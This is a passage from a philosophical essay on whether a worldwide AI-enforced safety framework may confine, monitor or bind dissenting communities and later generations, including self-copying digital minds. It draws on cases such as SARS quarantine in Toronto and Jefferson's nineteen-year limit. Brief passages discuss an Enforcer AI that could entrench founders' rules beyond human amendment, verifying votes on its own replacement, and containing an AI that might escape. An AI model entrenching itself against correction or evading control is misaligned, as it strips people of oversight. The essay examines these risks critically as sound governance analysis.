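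The U.S. Supreme Court set a much looser test in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). Smallpox was spreading in Cambridge in 1902, and the board of health ordered free vaccination for everyone who had not been successfully vaccinated in the previous five years. Henning Jacobson refused. He offered to prove that an earlier vaccination had made him seriously ill, but the trial court would not hear the evidence and fined him $5.

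The Supreme Court upheld Jacobson's fine. It held that judges should strike down a health law only if it has no "real or substantial relation" to health or plainly invades a constitutional right. It left the choice of means to the legislature. Jacobson's lawyers pointed out that many places were turning to sanitation and isolation instead of vaccination, but under this test nobody had to show that those methods would have failed in Cambridge. The Court acknowledged, however, that a measure might go so far beyond what safety required that courts would have to intervene.

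This leniency did limited harm in Jacobson's case, because the penalty was small and the law did not authorise anyone to vaccinate him by force. But in 1927 the same court cited the decision when it let Virginia sterilise a woman against her will. An Enforcer that had to meet only the *Jacobson* test could justify almost any restriction with some connection to safety. The judges were also thinking of a minority that lives in a community and benefits from its government, which is a poor description of holdouts.

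### Toronto, 2003

SARS, a new respiratory disease, killed 44 people in the Toronto area in 2003. Health officials did not yet know how it spread, so they asked people who might have caught it to stay at home, usually for about ten days. *Public perceptions of quarantine* (Tracy, Rea and Upshur, 2009) reports that 23,103 contacts required quarantine. Officials had to issue only 27 legal orders in the city, according to *Quarantine*, part of the report of Ontario's SARS Commission.

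Tracy and colleagues also cite a non-compliance rate of 0.1 per cent. Since 27 is about 0.1 per cent of 23,103, that figure probably counts only the people who needed an order and leaves out those who broke the rules undetected. *Understanding, compliance and psychological impact of the SARS quarantine experience* (Reynolds, Garay and colleagues, 2007) reports on a questionnaire posted to 1,912 adults who had been in quarantine in Durham Region, just east of Toronto, of whom 1,057 replied. Only 15.8 per cent said they had kept every rule, including sleeping alone and wearing a mask around their families, but 54.1 per cent said they had kept all the rules meant to protect the wider community, and 99.4 per cent said they had not gone out to socialise. The true figures may be lower, because people who broke the rules had reasons not to reply or not to admit it, and the study left out 13 people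 who had received legal orders.

An American team asked quarantined people why they had complied. The SARS Commission reports that 94 per cent of 195 health workers said their main reason was to avoid infecting others. In a separate poll of the public, none of the 68 people directly affected by quarantine named avoiding penalties as their main reason. Fear of losing income was the most common reason for not complying. Lost income was again an especially hard problem in a practice exercise that the team's leader later helped to run in San Diego (DiGiovanni, Bowen and colleagues, 2005, *Quarantine Stressing Voluntary Compliance*).

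This is good evidence that people will accept confinement without much force if they share its purpose. Officials could still use force, though. In Durham, anyone who threatened to leave, or whom officials could not reach by telephone, got a home visit (sometimes from the police) or a legal order. Like the people of Toronto, the community of 5,000 wants to prevent plagues. The state of 20 million does not share the members' aim, so we can infer little from Toronto about how it would behave.

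The quarantine also did some harm, but it is hard to say how much. Hawryluck, Gold and colleagues (2004), in *SARS Control and Psychological Effects of Quarantine, Toronto, Canada*, found symptoms of post-traumatic stress in 28.9 per cent of people who answered a web survey. Only 129 of more than 15,000 quarantined people took part, all of them volunteers. In an exchange of letters under the same title (Hull, Styra and colleagues, 2005), the American health official Harry Hull objected that distressed people may have been more likely to volunteer. He added that over two thirds of the sample were health workers, who were under great strain anyway.

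The Durham survey suggests that Hull was right about the size of the problem. Using the same scale and nearly the same cut-off, Reynolds and colleagues found such symptoms in 14.6 per cent of their respondents, or about one in seven. The rate was 22.4 per cent among health workers and 11.8 per cent among everyone else. A Durham sample with the same share of health workers as the web survey would have had a rate of about 19 per cent, so the mix of occupations explains part of the gap between the surveys. Self-selection may explain much of the rest.

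Toronto may also have confined far more people than it needed to. Lesley Jacobs, a professor at York University, found that the city quarantined 20,000 to 30,000 people while Hong Kong quarantined about 1,200, according to YFile, the university's news service. Doctors later learned that people without symptoms rarely passed SARS on. Officials could not have known this in March, but that excuse weakens the longer a measure lasts, so restrictions need regular review.

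Tracy and colleagues surveyed 500 residents of the Toronto area by telephone two years after the outbreak. Of these, 95 per cent thought health officials should have the power to order quarantine, 58 per cent would let officials lock up people who disobeyed, and 50 per cent supported using electronic bracelets and home cameras on those people. But 78 per cent also wanted people to be able to request a review of an order they disagreed with. Fewer than a third of the eligible people called took part, and only 4 per cent of participants came from a household that had been in quarantine. The survey therefore mostly shows what people would accept for others. A worldwide vote on monitoring a valley of 5,000 people would have the same weakness on a much larger scale.

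### West Point, 2014

Liberia's government relied far more on force when it tried to contain Ebola in West Point, a crowded district of the capital, Monrovia. Many residents already distrusted the government. On 16 August 2014, a crowd raided a school that officials had turned into an Ebola holding centre, and the patients fled. Four days later, soldiers and riot police closed off the district, home to perhaps 70,000 people, most of whom had no known contact with a patient.

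Residents woke to find they could not get to work or to outside markets. Some tried to break through the barricades, soldiers opened fire, and a fifteen-year-old boy, Shakie Kamara, died of his wounds. Food prices rose, and some people bribed their way out. The government had planned to keep the cordon for 21 days but gave up after ten.

Nobody can say how many infections the cordon prevented or caused, because no similar district was left open for comparison. The case does show how badly a cordon can work when the people inside have had no warning and little help. The political scientists Robert Blair, Benjamin Morse and Lily Tsai surveyed more than 1,500 Monrovia residents that December. People who distrusted the government were less likely to take precautions or follow its rules, although they understood the disease about as well as everyone else. People who had suffered hardship during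 the epidemic trusted the government less. The survey can't show whether the hardship or the distrust came first, but harsh measures may have reduced trust and so made later measures harder to apply without force.

An Enforcer could keep a border closed without anyone's trust, and nobody could bribe it. But members might still need cooperation from people inside to learn what sensors can't detect. A chemist in the valley who notices a colleague ordering odd supplies is more likely to report it to people who have treated the valley decently.

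### What members owe the people they confine

People in quarantine bear a burden so that others can be safe. Upshur, one of the researchers behind the telephone survey, had earlier argued that society must help them bear it, a principle he called reciprocity. In the survey, 87 per cent thought health officials should make sure that people in quarantine have food and shelter, with public money if necessary, and 69 per cent thought the government should pay them for missed work.

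Ontario was slow to compensate people quarantined during the SARS outbreak. Quarantine began in March 2003. In mid-April the province's premier said that governments could not afford to compensate everyone, but about a week later he promised that nobody would have to choose between "doing the right thing and putting food on their table". Health workers got a compensation programme in late May and other people in mid-June, when the outbreak was nearly over. Outside health care, full-time employees could get a basic payment of $500, and people with larger losses could claim up to $6,000. The SARS Commission concluded that every emergency plan should have a compensation scheme ready in advance.

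The duty is easier to fulfil for ten days than for a lifetime. If members closed the valley's border, they would have to replace the medicines and tools the community used to buy, let doctors in, and keep the post and telephones working. The Siracusa Principles allow even a detained person to be kept from contacting family, friends and lawyers for only a few days. Canada's federal government paid some quarantined health workers $400 a week. At that rate, supporting all 5,000 people would cost $104 million a year, or about 1.3 cents for each of 8 billion members. The members could hardly call this unaffordable, but paying it would not mean the community had consented, for the same reasons that compensation is a poor substitute for consent.

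### Four measures and two limits

Suppose the community has an AI system that helps in its chemistry workshop, and members fear that somebody will use it to design a pathogen that kills 100 million people. The risk is much higher than in the earlier example of a seceding valley. Members estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophe under four policies, ranked from mildest to harshest.

| Policy | Yearly risk | Average deaths a year | Meets a limit of 1 in 1 million? | Meets a limit of 1 in 3 million? |
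|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | No | No |
| Denying it chips | 1 in 50,000 | 2,000 | No | No |
| Remote monitoring | 1 in 2 million | 50 | Yes | No |
| Sealed border | 1 in 5 million | 20 | Yes | Yes |

Members can apply the rule of least restrictive means only after somebody has decided how much risk is acceptable. The mildest adequate measure is monitoring if they will tolerate a risk of 1 in 1 million, but sealing the border if they will tolerate only 1 in 3 million, even though the community has done nothing different. Whoever sets the limit therefore largely decides what happens to the valley.

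That gives members a way to cheat. If they wanted to seal the valley, they could choose a limit that only a sealed border would meet and then claim that they had no choice under the test. To prevent this, they would have to set the limit before considering any particular holdout and apply it to themselves. If a laboratory in a member's city runs a risk of 1 in 500,000 a year and nobody closes it, members can't fairly demand 1 in 3 million from the valley. The limit would also have to allow for the number of holdouts, because their risks add up.

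The estimates are also much less certain than they look. Nobody has the records needed to distinguish a yearly risk of 1 in 2 million from one of 1 in 5 million. If the estimate for monitoring could be wrong by a factor of two, the true risk might be anywhere from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 4 million, and monitoring might meet the stricter limit. Members have the burden of proof, so they should not seal the border because of such a small difference.

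Unlike a fixed limit, proportionality compares the deaths each further restriction prevents with the coercion it adds. Denying chips to the valley prevents an average of 98,000 deaths a year, and monitoring prevents another 1,950. Replacing monitoring with a sealed border prevents 30 more but confines 5,000 people, which is one death prevented for every 167 person-years of confinement. Thirty lives a year matter a great deal, but members could probably save more people with less coercion by spending the border money elsewhere.

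All this assumes that monitoring is less restrictive than a sealed border. Most people would probably agree, but the community might not. Its members could still farm, pray and raise families as their faith requires behind a sealed border, while living under observation would violate that faith every day. If they see it that way, the sealed border is the less restrictive measure for them, and they should choose it even under the looser limit, where both measures are safe enough.

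The Siracusa Principles don't specify whose ranking counts, but they do require limits to be interpreted strictly and in favour of the right at stake. It seems reasonable to let the community choose between measures that both meet the limit. The choice costs the members little, and they would not have to judge whether its beliefs are sensible. Its vote would not settle the matter for everyone in the valley, however. Some residents might prefer a sensor to losing their customers outside, and rule four still entitles them to leave. The border would therefore need a gate where people could pass after an inspection for pathogens and equipment. (Children can't make that choice for themselves, which is a separate problem.)

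### How far the comparison with disease goes

The community chose to refuse, while nobody chooses to catch SARS. Its refusal may also last for centuries, while a person quarantined for SARS who does not fall ill is free after ten days.

A quarantine that ends only when the community signs the framework is a way of forcing it to join, although it might seem easier to justify because people can end their confinement whenever they like by signing. Release should therefore depend on the danger the community poses. If the community dismantles its AI system and can show this in a way its faith allows, the restrictions should end, even if it still refuses to join.

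Unlike a virus, refusal is also not dangerous in itself. A person who has sat beside a SARS patient may be infectious regardless of her views, but a community that refuses sensors may have no laboratory at all. The framework's members would therefore need some evidence of danger beyond the refusal, such as orders for unusual equipment.

The case of Mary Mallon, an Irish-born cook in New York, is closer to that of a holdout. She carried typhoid for life without feeling ill and did not believe that she was infecting anyone. The city isolated her in 1907 and released her in 1910 on her promise to stop cooking. In 1915 officials found her cooking at a maternity hospital where 25 people had caught typhoid and two had died. They confined her again until her death in 1938. The city had good reason to stop her because she had chosen to cook, even though she had not chosen the infection. But 23 more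 years of isolation is hard to defend when the city left many other healthy carriers free. Paying her properly to do different work might have been enough.

The philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso use quarantine to explain how a society could restrain dangerous people without blaming them. They doubt that anyone has the kind of free will that would make them deserve to suffer for what they do. But they argue that the right to protect ourselves and others allows us to restrain a violent criminal, just as it allows us to isolate someone who carries a deadly disease through no fault of their own. By the same reasoning, we may not restrain people more than safety requires or make their lives needlessly unpleasant, and we should try to remove the causes of the danger.

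A person can accept these limits without sharing their doubts about free will, and the limits fit sincere holdouts well. Members can close the community's workshop without deciding that the community is wicked or foolish, and they have no reason to add hardships as a punishment for refusing. The philosopher Saul Smilansky objects that if fairness to people who don't deserve confinement requires making it pleasant, it will no longer deter anyone. This hardly matters for the 5,000, who aren't weighing penalties, but a strategic holdout might find a well-paid quarantine attractive.

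Critics also worry that the quarantine model would let the state lock up people who have committed no crime but seem likely to. Caruso and Pereboom can reply that our predictions are too unreliable to justify this. An Enforcer might make much better predictions, which would weaken this reply. Members would then need another reason to leave these people alone, such as Nozick's point that someone who has not yet decided to do wrong may decide not to.

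### North Sentinel Island

Some isolation protects the people who are isolated. North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, belongs to India, but its inhabitants, perhaps 50 to 200 people, have driven off most visitors with arrows. In 1880 a British officer took six of them to the colonial settlement at Port Blair, where they fell ill and two died. Because the islanders probably have little immunity to common diseases, India bans anyone from coming within five nautical miles. When they killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who landed illegally in 2018, the police arrested people who had helped him get there and left the islanders alone.

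The law restricts outsiders but leaves the islanders free to travel as far as their canoes can take them. Ramsahoye cites the island as an example of how distance once protected cultures from outside interference, and argues that modern transport and communications have ended this protection. The islanders' isolation now depends on India's willingness to enforce it.

A similar rule would suit the solitary individual well. Members could keep their drones and salesmen out of his woods and lose almost nothing, since he has only an axe. The rule would suit the community only after it had given up its workshop and AI system. India can leave the islanders alone partly because they can't harm anyone in Delhi. If the valley could release a plague, members would need to control what went in and out as well as keep themselves away.

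Protective isolation also raises a problem of consent. The arrows are good evidence that the islanders don't want visitors, but an islander who would like to see a doctor has no way to learn that doctors exist. The 5,000 know what they are refusing, and members can ask them whether they still refuse. Members should keep asking, because a rule that outsiders maintain for people who have never had the choice explained to them can easily outlast those people's wish for it.

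### Sealing a valley or stopping a machine

Governments usually seal off whole groups because they can't tell which people are dangerous. In 1900 San Francisco quarantined Chinatown after a suspected case of plague, drawing the boundary to leave out buildings owned by white people. A federal court ended the quarantine in *Jew Ho v. Williamson*, finding that it discriminated against the Chinese and that confining thousands of people together would spread plague rather than stop it.

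A precise Enforcer would rarely need such a boundary. It could stop a gene-synthesis machine at the entrance to the valley and let the flour through. It could require any machine already inside to refuse dangerous sequences, or close one barn and leave the other farms alone. If the danger was that a powerful AI might escape, it could cut the computer's outside connection without confining anyone. When one of these measures is available and works, sealing the valley is not the least restrictive means.

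But a precise measure requires information, which the Enforcer usually gets by watching the community. To close the right barn, it has to know what is in all of them. A precise measure may therefore restore the community's freedom of movement but take away its privacy, which is a bad trade by the community's own standards.

A detector that looked only for engineered pathogens and recorded nothing else might avoid this. Whether the community could accept it would depend on what its faith forbids. The community may object to being seen by any mind, to strangers keeping records, or to foreign machines on its land, and members would have to ask which. The detector would also need to be very accurate. If the valley had 1,000 households and each had a detector that gave a false alarm once in 10,000 days, there would be about 36 false alarms a year. If each one led to a search, the community would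 no longer be watched constantly but would be raided often.

Sealing off a group might be justified for a short time. If a pathogen escaped in the valley and nobody yet knew who had caught it, members could seal it off for the incubation period, provided they sent in food, doctors and news. A permanent seal is much harder to defend, unless the community prefers one to the detectors.

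## People born or created after the founding

A framework or a sealed border could outlast everyone who accepted it. A century after the founding, nearly everyone alive would be younger than the framework. They would never have signed or refused it, so they would begin as neither willing members nor holdouts. The founders' consent can't settle what these later people owe unless one generation can consent for the next.

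### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson denied that one generation could bind the next. In a September 1789 letter to James Madison, he argued that the earth belongs to the living "in usufruct", meaning that they may use it but have to pass it on undiminished. He held that the dead have no rights over it, so a generation can't leave its debts or its laws to the next. In his view, generations relate to each other as independent nations do.

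To work out how long a law could last, Jefferson first imagined a generation whose members all turned 21 on the same day and died together 34 years later. They could bind themselves for 34 years at first, for 33 a year later, and so on. Real generations overlap, so he then calculated how long it would take for half the adults alive when a law began to die. He used the French naturalist Buffon's table of 23,994 deaths. A society with 23,994 births a year would have 617,703 people, 348,417 of them over 21, and half of those adults would die within 18 years and 8 months. Jefferson rounded this to 19 years and wrote that enforcing a constitution for longer was "an act of force and not of right".

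Jefferson applied the same limit to debt. Suppose Louis XV's generation had borrowed from bankers in Genoa, spent the money on food and drink, and promised 12.5 per cent a year for ever, starting after 19 years. He thought the next generation would owe the bankers nothing.

Jefferson answered the objection that the living can repeal any law they dislike. He argued that people can more easily control a law that expires than one they must repeal, because factions, bribery and unequal representation often stop a majority from getting its way. Agmon (2016), in *Could Present Laws Legitimately Bind Future Generations?*, argues by analogy that if a foreign country declared that its laws applied in the United States, Americans would not accept its authority merely because they could repeal those laws by majority vote.

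In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), Madison admired the idea but doubted it would work. He replied that nature gives the living only the unimproved earth, and that people who enjoy the improvements made by the dead owe something in return. A debt taken on to repel an invader may benefit people not yet born, and 19 years may be too short to repay it. Madison required only that later generations not owe more than they had received. The example framework could meet this condition as long as it prevents plagues. If doctors learned to cure any engineered disease, however, the monitoring would still burden people after most of its benefit had gone.

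Madison also feared instability. A government that had to be re-established every 19 years would lose the respect that comes with age, encourage factions, and risk a period with no government at all. If property laws lapsed too, people would fight over what should replace them. Even a short gap in the framework could be disastrous. If the second rule expired because voters could not agree, anybody could start culturing a plague. Members could keep the old rules in force until voters agreed on new ones, but then a deadlock would preserve the founders' rules indefinitely, which is what Jefferson wanted to prevent.

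Madison's solution was to infer assent wherever people had not dissented. He pointed out that even majority rule binds a minority only because everyone has accepted it, and someone who has just come of age has not expressly accepted anything. Without tacit assent, a country would need express agreement from each new adult. Getting that agreement was impractical in 1790, but an AI could easily ask each of the roughly 130 million people who now come of age every year.

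### Children and passengers

In the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke writes that a father's promises bind him but not his children, because a grown son is as free as his father was. He thought that people consent to join a society individually as they come of age, and that this consent goes unnoticed because they don't give it all at once. His example is a child born in France to English parents, who is at first a subject of neither king and may choose a country as an adult.

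By the same reasoning, parents can't refuse on their children's behalf. The community of 5,000 may stay out of the framework, but a daughter who comes of age there is free to join.

Locke did allow a father to influence the choice by leaving his land on condition that his son joins the commonwealth it belongs to, a condition governments generally insist on. The son still has a choice if he can give up the farm and live elsewhere, but not if all land carries the same condition. The community could set the opposite condition and leave its farms only to children who refuse the sensors, in which case a son who wanted to join the framework would lose his home.

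Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, denied that staying in a country shows consent. He argued that people can consent only if they think they have a choice, and that most people believe they owe allegiance by birth. A poor artisan who speaks no foreign language and lives on his daily wages can't realistically leave. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who does not accept the captain's authority by staying on board, because he would drown if he jumped off. Rousseau held that residence shows consent, but he made a similar concession by limiting this rule to free states. Under a worldwide framework, even people with the means to emigrate would have nowhere outside it to go.

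Hume still thought that people should generally obey the government they are born under. If human generations replaced each other all at once, as butterflies do, each could choose its own government. But because people are born and die every hour, he thought stability required the young mostly to follow the constitution they find. That is a good reason to keep rules that work, but Hume did not claim that it amounts to consent. He also observed that subjects grow used to rulers who began as usurpers, and come to believe that long possession has given those rulers a right to rule. People who grow up with a sensor in the kitchen may sincerely approve of it, but their approval would be weak evidence that the founders had a right to put it there.

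### What free consent would require

The philosopher Michael Otsuka tried to solve Jefferson's problem in the last chapter of *Libertarianism Without Inequality* (2003). He could not rely on custom, because he makes people's consent both necessary and sufficient for legitimate authority, as Bertram explains in *Libertarianism without inequality (6)* (2004).

Otsuka thinks Jefferson's plan would be workable, with the term adjusted to 20 years for modern lifespans. According to Agmon, Otsuka points to Britain and Israel, where a simple majority in parliament can change the basic laws but seldom changes them drastically. The plan still fails to get everyone's consent, because some people come of age between votes. Agmon calls them a lost generation. By Jefferson's own figures, 10,675 people would turn 21 every year, and about half of all adults would never have voted on the constitution by the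 next vote. Voting every four years would shrink this group but increase the risk of the instability Madison feared.

Even people who vote may not consent. Agmon describes Mohanad, a Palestinian who became an Israeli citizen after Jewish forces conquered his city in 1948. He votes because it helps protect his interests, so his voting doesn't show that he accepts Israel's authority. A young woman in the valley might likewise vote against stricter monitoring without accepting the framework.

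Otsuka therefore wants to change the world so that residence does show consent. According to Agmon, Otsuka sets three conditions. Worldly resources must be distributed equally enough that everyone can afford to move, there must be many political societies to choose from, and a body above these societies must draw their boundaries, settle their disputes and keep the distribution equal.

For someone growing up in the valley, this would mean receiving enough land or money at adulthood to start again elsewhere, and having a choice of societies that differ in more than their taxes and festivals. The wealth that AI might create could pay for the new start, but the framework prevents such a choice as long as every society has the same monitoring. Nobody could move beyond the reach of the body that supervises the societies, a weakness it would share with Alexander's UniGov.

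Bertram (2004), in *If the past is another country, how about a declaration of independence?*, asks whether conditions this demanding are a reason to stop basing authority on consent. In a comment on the post, the political theorist Jacob Levy argues that Jefferson's problem rules out either consent theory or the idea that any state can be legitimate, and he leans towards giving up consent theory. Founders who only want to stop people from releasing plagues could accept this, because they don't need consent for that. Giving up consent theory would be much more awkward for founders who said the framework was binding because people had signed it.

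### A constitution that nobody needs to uphold

Ordinary constitutions last only while enough judges, officials and soldiers go along with them. This gives later generations a last resort when the amendment procedure is too strict. The first American constitution, the Articles of Confederation, could be amended only if all thirteen states agreed. The delegates who met in 1787 ignored this rule and wrote a new constitution that took effect once nine states had ratified it, which an Enforcer loyal to the Articles would have prevented.

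If founders stored their intentions in an AGI and reloaded the original whenever its successors drifted, as MacAskill imagines, the rules could survive even after everyone alive had rejected them. A constitution's age would then no longer be even weak evidence that people accept it. Later generations could also no longer ignore it, so they would need an effective formal power to change it. Jefferson's case for laws that expire is therefore stronger under an Enforcer than it was in 1789.

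Someone would also need to tell an Enforcer when its instructions had expired. If it counted the votes on its own replacement, nobody could be sure that a vote to keep it was genuine. People independent of the Enforcer would have to run the count, and the Enforcer would have to accept their result.

If medicine let people live for several centuries, half the founding adults might still be alive after 200 years, and Jefferson's formula would let their laws stand all that time. Their grandchildren would have had no part in making those laws, even though many of the people who made them would still be alive.

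### Asking the valley's children

Suppose 60 young people in the valley turn eighteen each year. The members could give them a say through periodic renewal, amendment rights, or an individual offer of membership at adulthood.

With renewal every 19 years, 1,140 children of holdouts would come of age between votes. If only members could vote, they would have no say because their parents had refused to join. If everyone could vote, they would be a tiny part of an electorate of billions. Renewal protects a new generation from an old one, but gives little protection to a small minority within the new generation.

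Amendment rights leave the founders with more power than renewal votes do. Suppose 70 per cent of voters wanted to drop the third rule. The rule would lapse if renewal needed a simple majority, but survive if amendments needed three quarters. *Whose Constitution?* (2019) compares permanent constitutions, constitutions that expire, constitutional conventions and reform commissions. It finds very rigid constitutions incompatible with justice between generations and recommends commissions that meet at fixed intervals. A commission could hold hearings in the valley without letting the ban on pathogens lapse, though young people there would still depend on outsiders' votes.

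An offer of membership lets each of the 60 decide for herself, much as Locke described. If 40 accept and 20 decline, the framework gains authority only over the 40. The Amish, a Christian group in North America, similarly let young people decide whether to join the church, often at around 20, rather than baptising them as infants. In the stricter churches, members who leave after baptism face shunning, but people who never joined do not. The framework could likewise let anyone who declines keep the status her parents had, without a penalty.

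Most young Amish people join the church, but their choice is not entirely free. They usually leave school at about fourteen, and leaving the community can mean losing their family and friends. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court exempted Amish parents from a law that required children to attend school until sixteen. Justice William Douglas objected that only one of the three children in the case had testified about her views.

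The valley's children would therefore need some education about life outside and someone independent to talk to, which is the purpose of UniGov's visiting teacher. Their parents might accept a human teacher more readily than a sensor. Members' children should get the same lessons and the same offer, because otherwise only the children of people who refused would be able to refuse.

Acceptance causes a practical problem if the new member still lives with her parents, because a sensor that monitors her will also monitor them. She could carry a detector that records only what she does. If nobody can build one, the members could postpone monitoring her until she moves out.

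If the community has chosen a sealed border instead of monitoring, children grow up behind it without having made that choice. Parents may decide where a small child lives, but their decision can't justify confining her when she is thirty. She has to be allowed to leave once she is an adult, and she will need money to live on outside. Giving $50,000 to each of the 60 would cost the members at most $3 million a year. The offer should also stay open, since someone who declines at eighteen may want to leave at forty.

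### When newcomers can copy themselves

Human populations take decades to double, which gives institutions time to adjust. Digital minds, which could be AIs or detailed copies of human brains running on computers, might multiply much faster. Nobody knows whether a digital mind could be a person, and some philosophers think it couldn't. If it could, the framework's members would have to decide how many votes its copies should get.

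Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), point out that digital minds could reproduce as quickly as someone supplied computers to run them, and that equal political rights would be hard to combine with such growth. If the founders neither die nor increase in number while the population doubles *n* times, their share of it is

1 / 2ⁿ.

After the population doubles ten times, its founding members make up at most 1 in 1,024, or just under 0.1 per cent. Ten doublings take 250 years if the population doubles every 25 years, but ten months if it doubles every month. With enough computers, a single mind whose copies doubled every day would outnumber 8 billion humans in 33 days.

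Jefferson's formula fails here because it counts deaths. In the steady population he assumed, newcomers become half of all adults when half of the original adults have died. In a population that doubles every month, newcomers are half the total after one month, even if no founder has died.

If newly created digital minds had equal votes, anyone who could afford enough computers could win an election. Someone might run 9 billion copies of one loyal mind, and the copies could vote to repeal the rule against attacking people. But if the founders keep a veto, then after the population doubles ten times, fewer than one person in a thousand could block everyone else forever, merely because they arrived first. Jefferson objected to the dead binding the living, and the newcomers could make a similar complaint about founders who were still alive.

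Copies could instead share their original's vote, which would remove the incentive to make copies for political gain. That seems fair just after copying, when the copies think almost exactly alike, but after fifty years apart they might disagree as much as siblings, who each get their own vote. Alternatively, any change could require separate majorities of humans and digital minds. This would protect each group from the other, but a deadlock would again preserve the founders' rules.

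A limit on how fast anyone may create new voters seems easier to defend, because it takes no vote away from anyone who already exists. If the electorate could grow by only 2 per cent a year, it would take about 35 years to double, and ten doublings would take about 350 years. Some people would break the limit, and the members should penalise them rather than the extra minds they made, who did not choose to be created illegally.

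### Whether a copy inherits consent

Suppose a digital mind called Ada signs the framework, and a copy of her starts running the next morning. The copy remembers reading the four rules and agreeing to them, although it did not exist at the time.

Locke's writings can support either answer to whether a copy of a signatory is bound by the original's agreement. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, he held that someone is the same person as whoever did the past actions she is conscious of having done. On that view, a copy who remembers signing seems to be the person who signed. But he also held that nobody can bind another adult by an agreement, and once the copy and the original are living separate lives, it is hard to treat them as one person.

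A practical reason to let obligations pass to copies is that Ada could otherwise escape a debt by copying herself and deleting the original. But she agreed to one yearly contribution and one set of sensors, and she may never have considered what a thousand copies would owe. A copy started the morning after she signs has all of her reasons for signing, but one started from a backup fifty years later may find that the members have amended every rule Ada agreed to.

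A sensible compromise would be to presume that a recent copy of a member agrees to the framework, tell it so, and let it withdraw within a year without penalty. Members would also have to presume refusal when the original had refused, so a copy of a holdout would start as a holdout.

Inherited consent would also be easy to exploit. Suppose the members ask 1,000 digital minds to join, and only one agrees. They then make 999,000 copies of it. The population is now one million, and 99.9 per cent of it supports the framework, even though 999 of the 1,000 minds that decided independently refused. Bostrom and Shulman similarly warn in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that one unusually compliant worker could be copied into an enormous exploited workforce. They conclude that informed consent would not reliably protect such minds.

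### Minds designed to agree

Members able to design minds could build ones that always agree, like the people in Ramsahoye's closed communities who never want to leave.

If a mind was designed to accept the framework, its agreement would be weak evidence that the framework was good. Suppose you think a framework is as likely to be good as bad, and that an ordinary person would accept a good one nine times in ten and a bad one three times in ten. If she accepts, your confidence that it is good should rise from 50 to 75 per cent, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. A mind designed to accept whatever its maker proposes would accept either kind every time, so its agreement should leave you at 50 per cent.

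Consent also gives someone authority he did not have before. A founder who builds a mind that has to consent is giving that authority to himself. The mind's happiness still matters, because a framework its members enjoy is better than one they hate. Under Simmons's distinction, this happiness helps justify the framework but does not make it legitimate.

The members might reply that human upbringing is no different from designing a mind. Children in the valley learn from infancy that God forbids them to live under observation, so perhaps their refusal is worth no more than a designed mind's agreement. The philosopher Steve Petersen, who defends building robots that want to serve us, makes a related argument that genes and upbringing shape what humans want too, and people still regard those wants as their own.

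Petersen is right that nobody chooses the values they start with. But parents have poor control over the values their children end up with. Children hear other ideas, argue, and sometimes leave, whereas a designer could test a billion minds and keep only a design that never refuses. Meaningful consent depends on whether someone could come to reject the values she was given and safely act on that rejection. A designed mind that might really have refused can therefore give meaningful consent. By the same standard, if parents in the valley hid every alternative from their children, the children's refusal would be weak evidence of what they want.

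### Self-respect and freedom

In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza propose two rules for designing AIs that deserve as much moral consideration as humans. Designers should give these AIs a proper sense of their own worth and leave them free to explore values other than the ones they started with. They give the example of a conscious space probe whose makers designed it to want to die on a mission into the Sun. Schwitzgebel and Garza think the makers have done something wrong even if the probe is delighted to go.

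Under these rules, the framework's members could create minds inclined to like the framework, but they would have to let those minds hear from its critics, take time to decide, and refuse without being switched off. A mind that wakes on the members' computers and stops running if it refuses is in the same position as Hume's passenger.

Hardly anyone would accept breeding humans to be contented slaves, yet one defense of making the cheerful probe would also excuse that. The defense is that the probe has nothing to complain about, because if its makers had given it more self-respect, they would have made a different probe and this one would never have existed.

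The objection that designers could fake the freedom is harder to answer. They might let a mind explore other values for a thousand hours, knowing that its temperament would always bring it back to the designers' values. Outsiders could check by running many minds of the same design in different surroundings to see whether any refused. But if these minds are persons, the experiments would need their consent too.

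A digital mind that is free to explore other values might decide that attacking people is acceptable. Human children have the same freedom, and societies deal with the danger by restraining what people do. Members could restrain what digital minds do in the same way, with tighter limits on those that can copy themselves quickly, and would not need to design disagreement out of them.

That solution does not work for the Enforcer. If the Enforcer were a person, Schwitzgebel and Garza's rules would leave it free to reject its job, and the members could not rely on it. If its designers denied it that freedom, everyone's safety would depend on a servant designed to agree to its job. Schwitzgebel and Garza also advise against creating AIs whose moral status is unclear. Founders who followed that advice would build an Enforcer that was plainly not a person, but nobody yet knows how to be sure of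 that with a system so capable.
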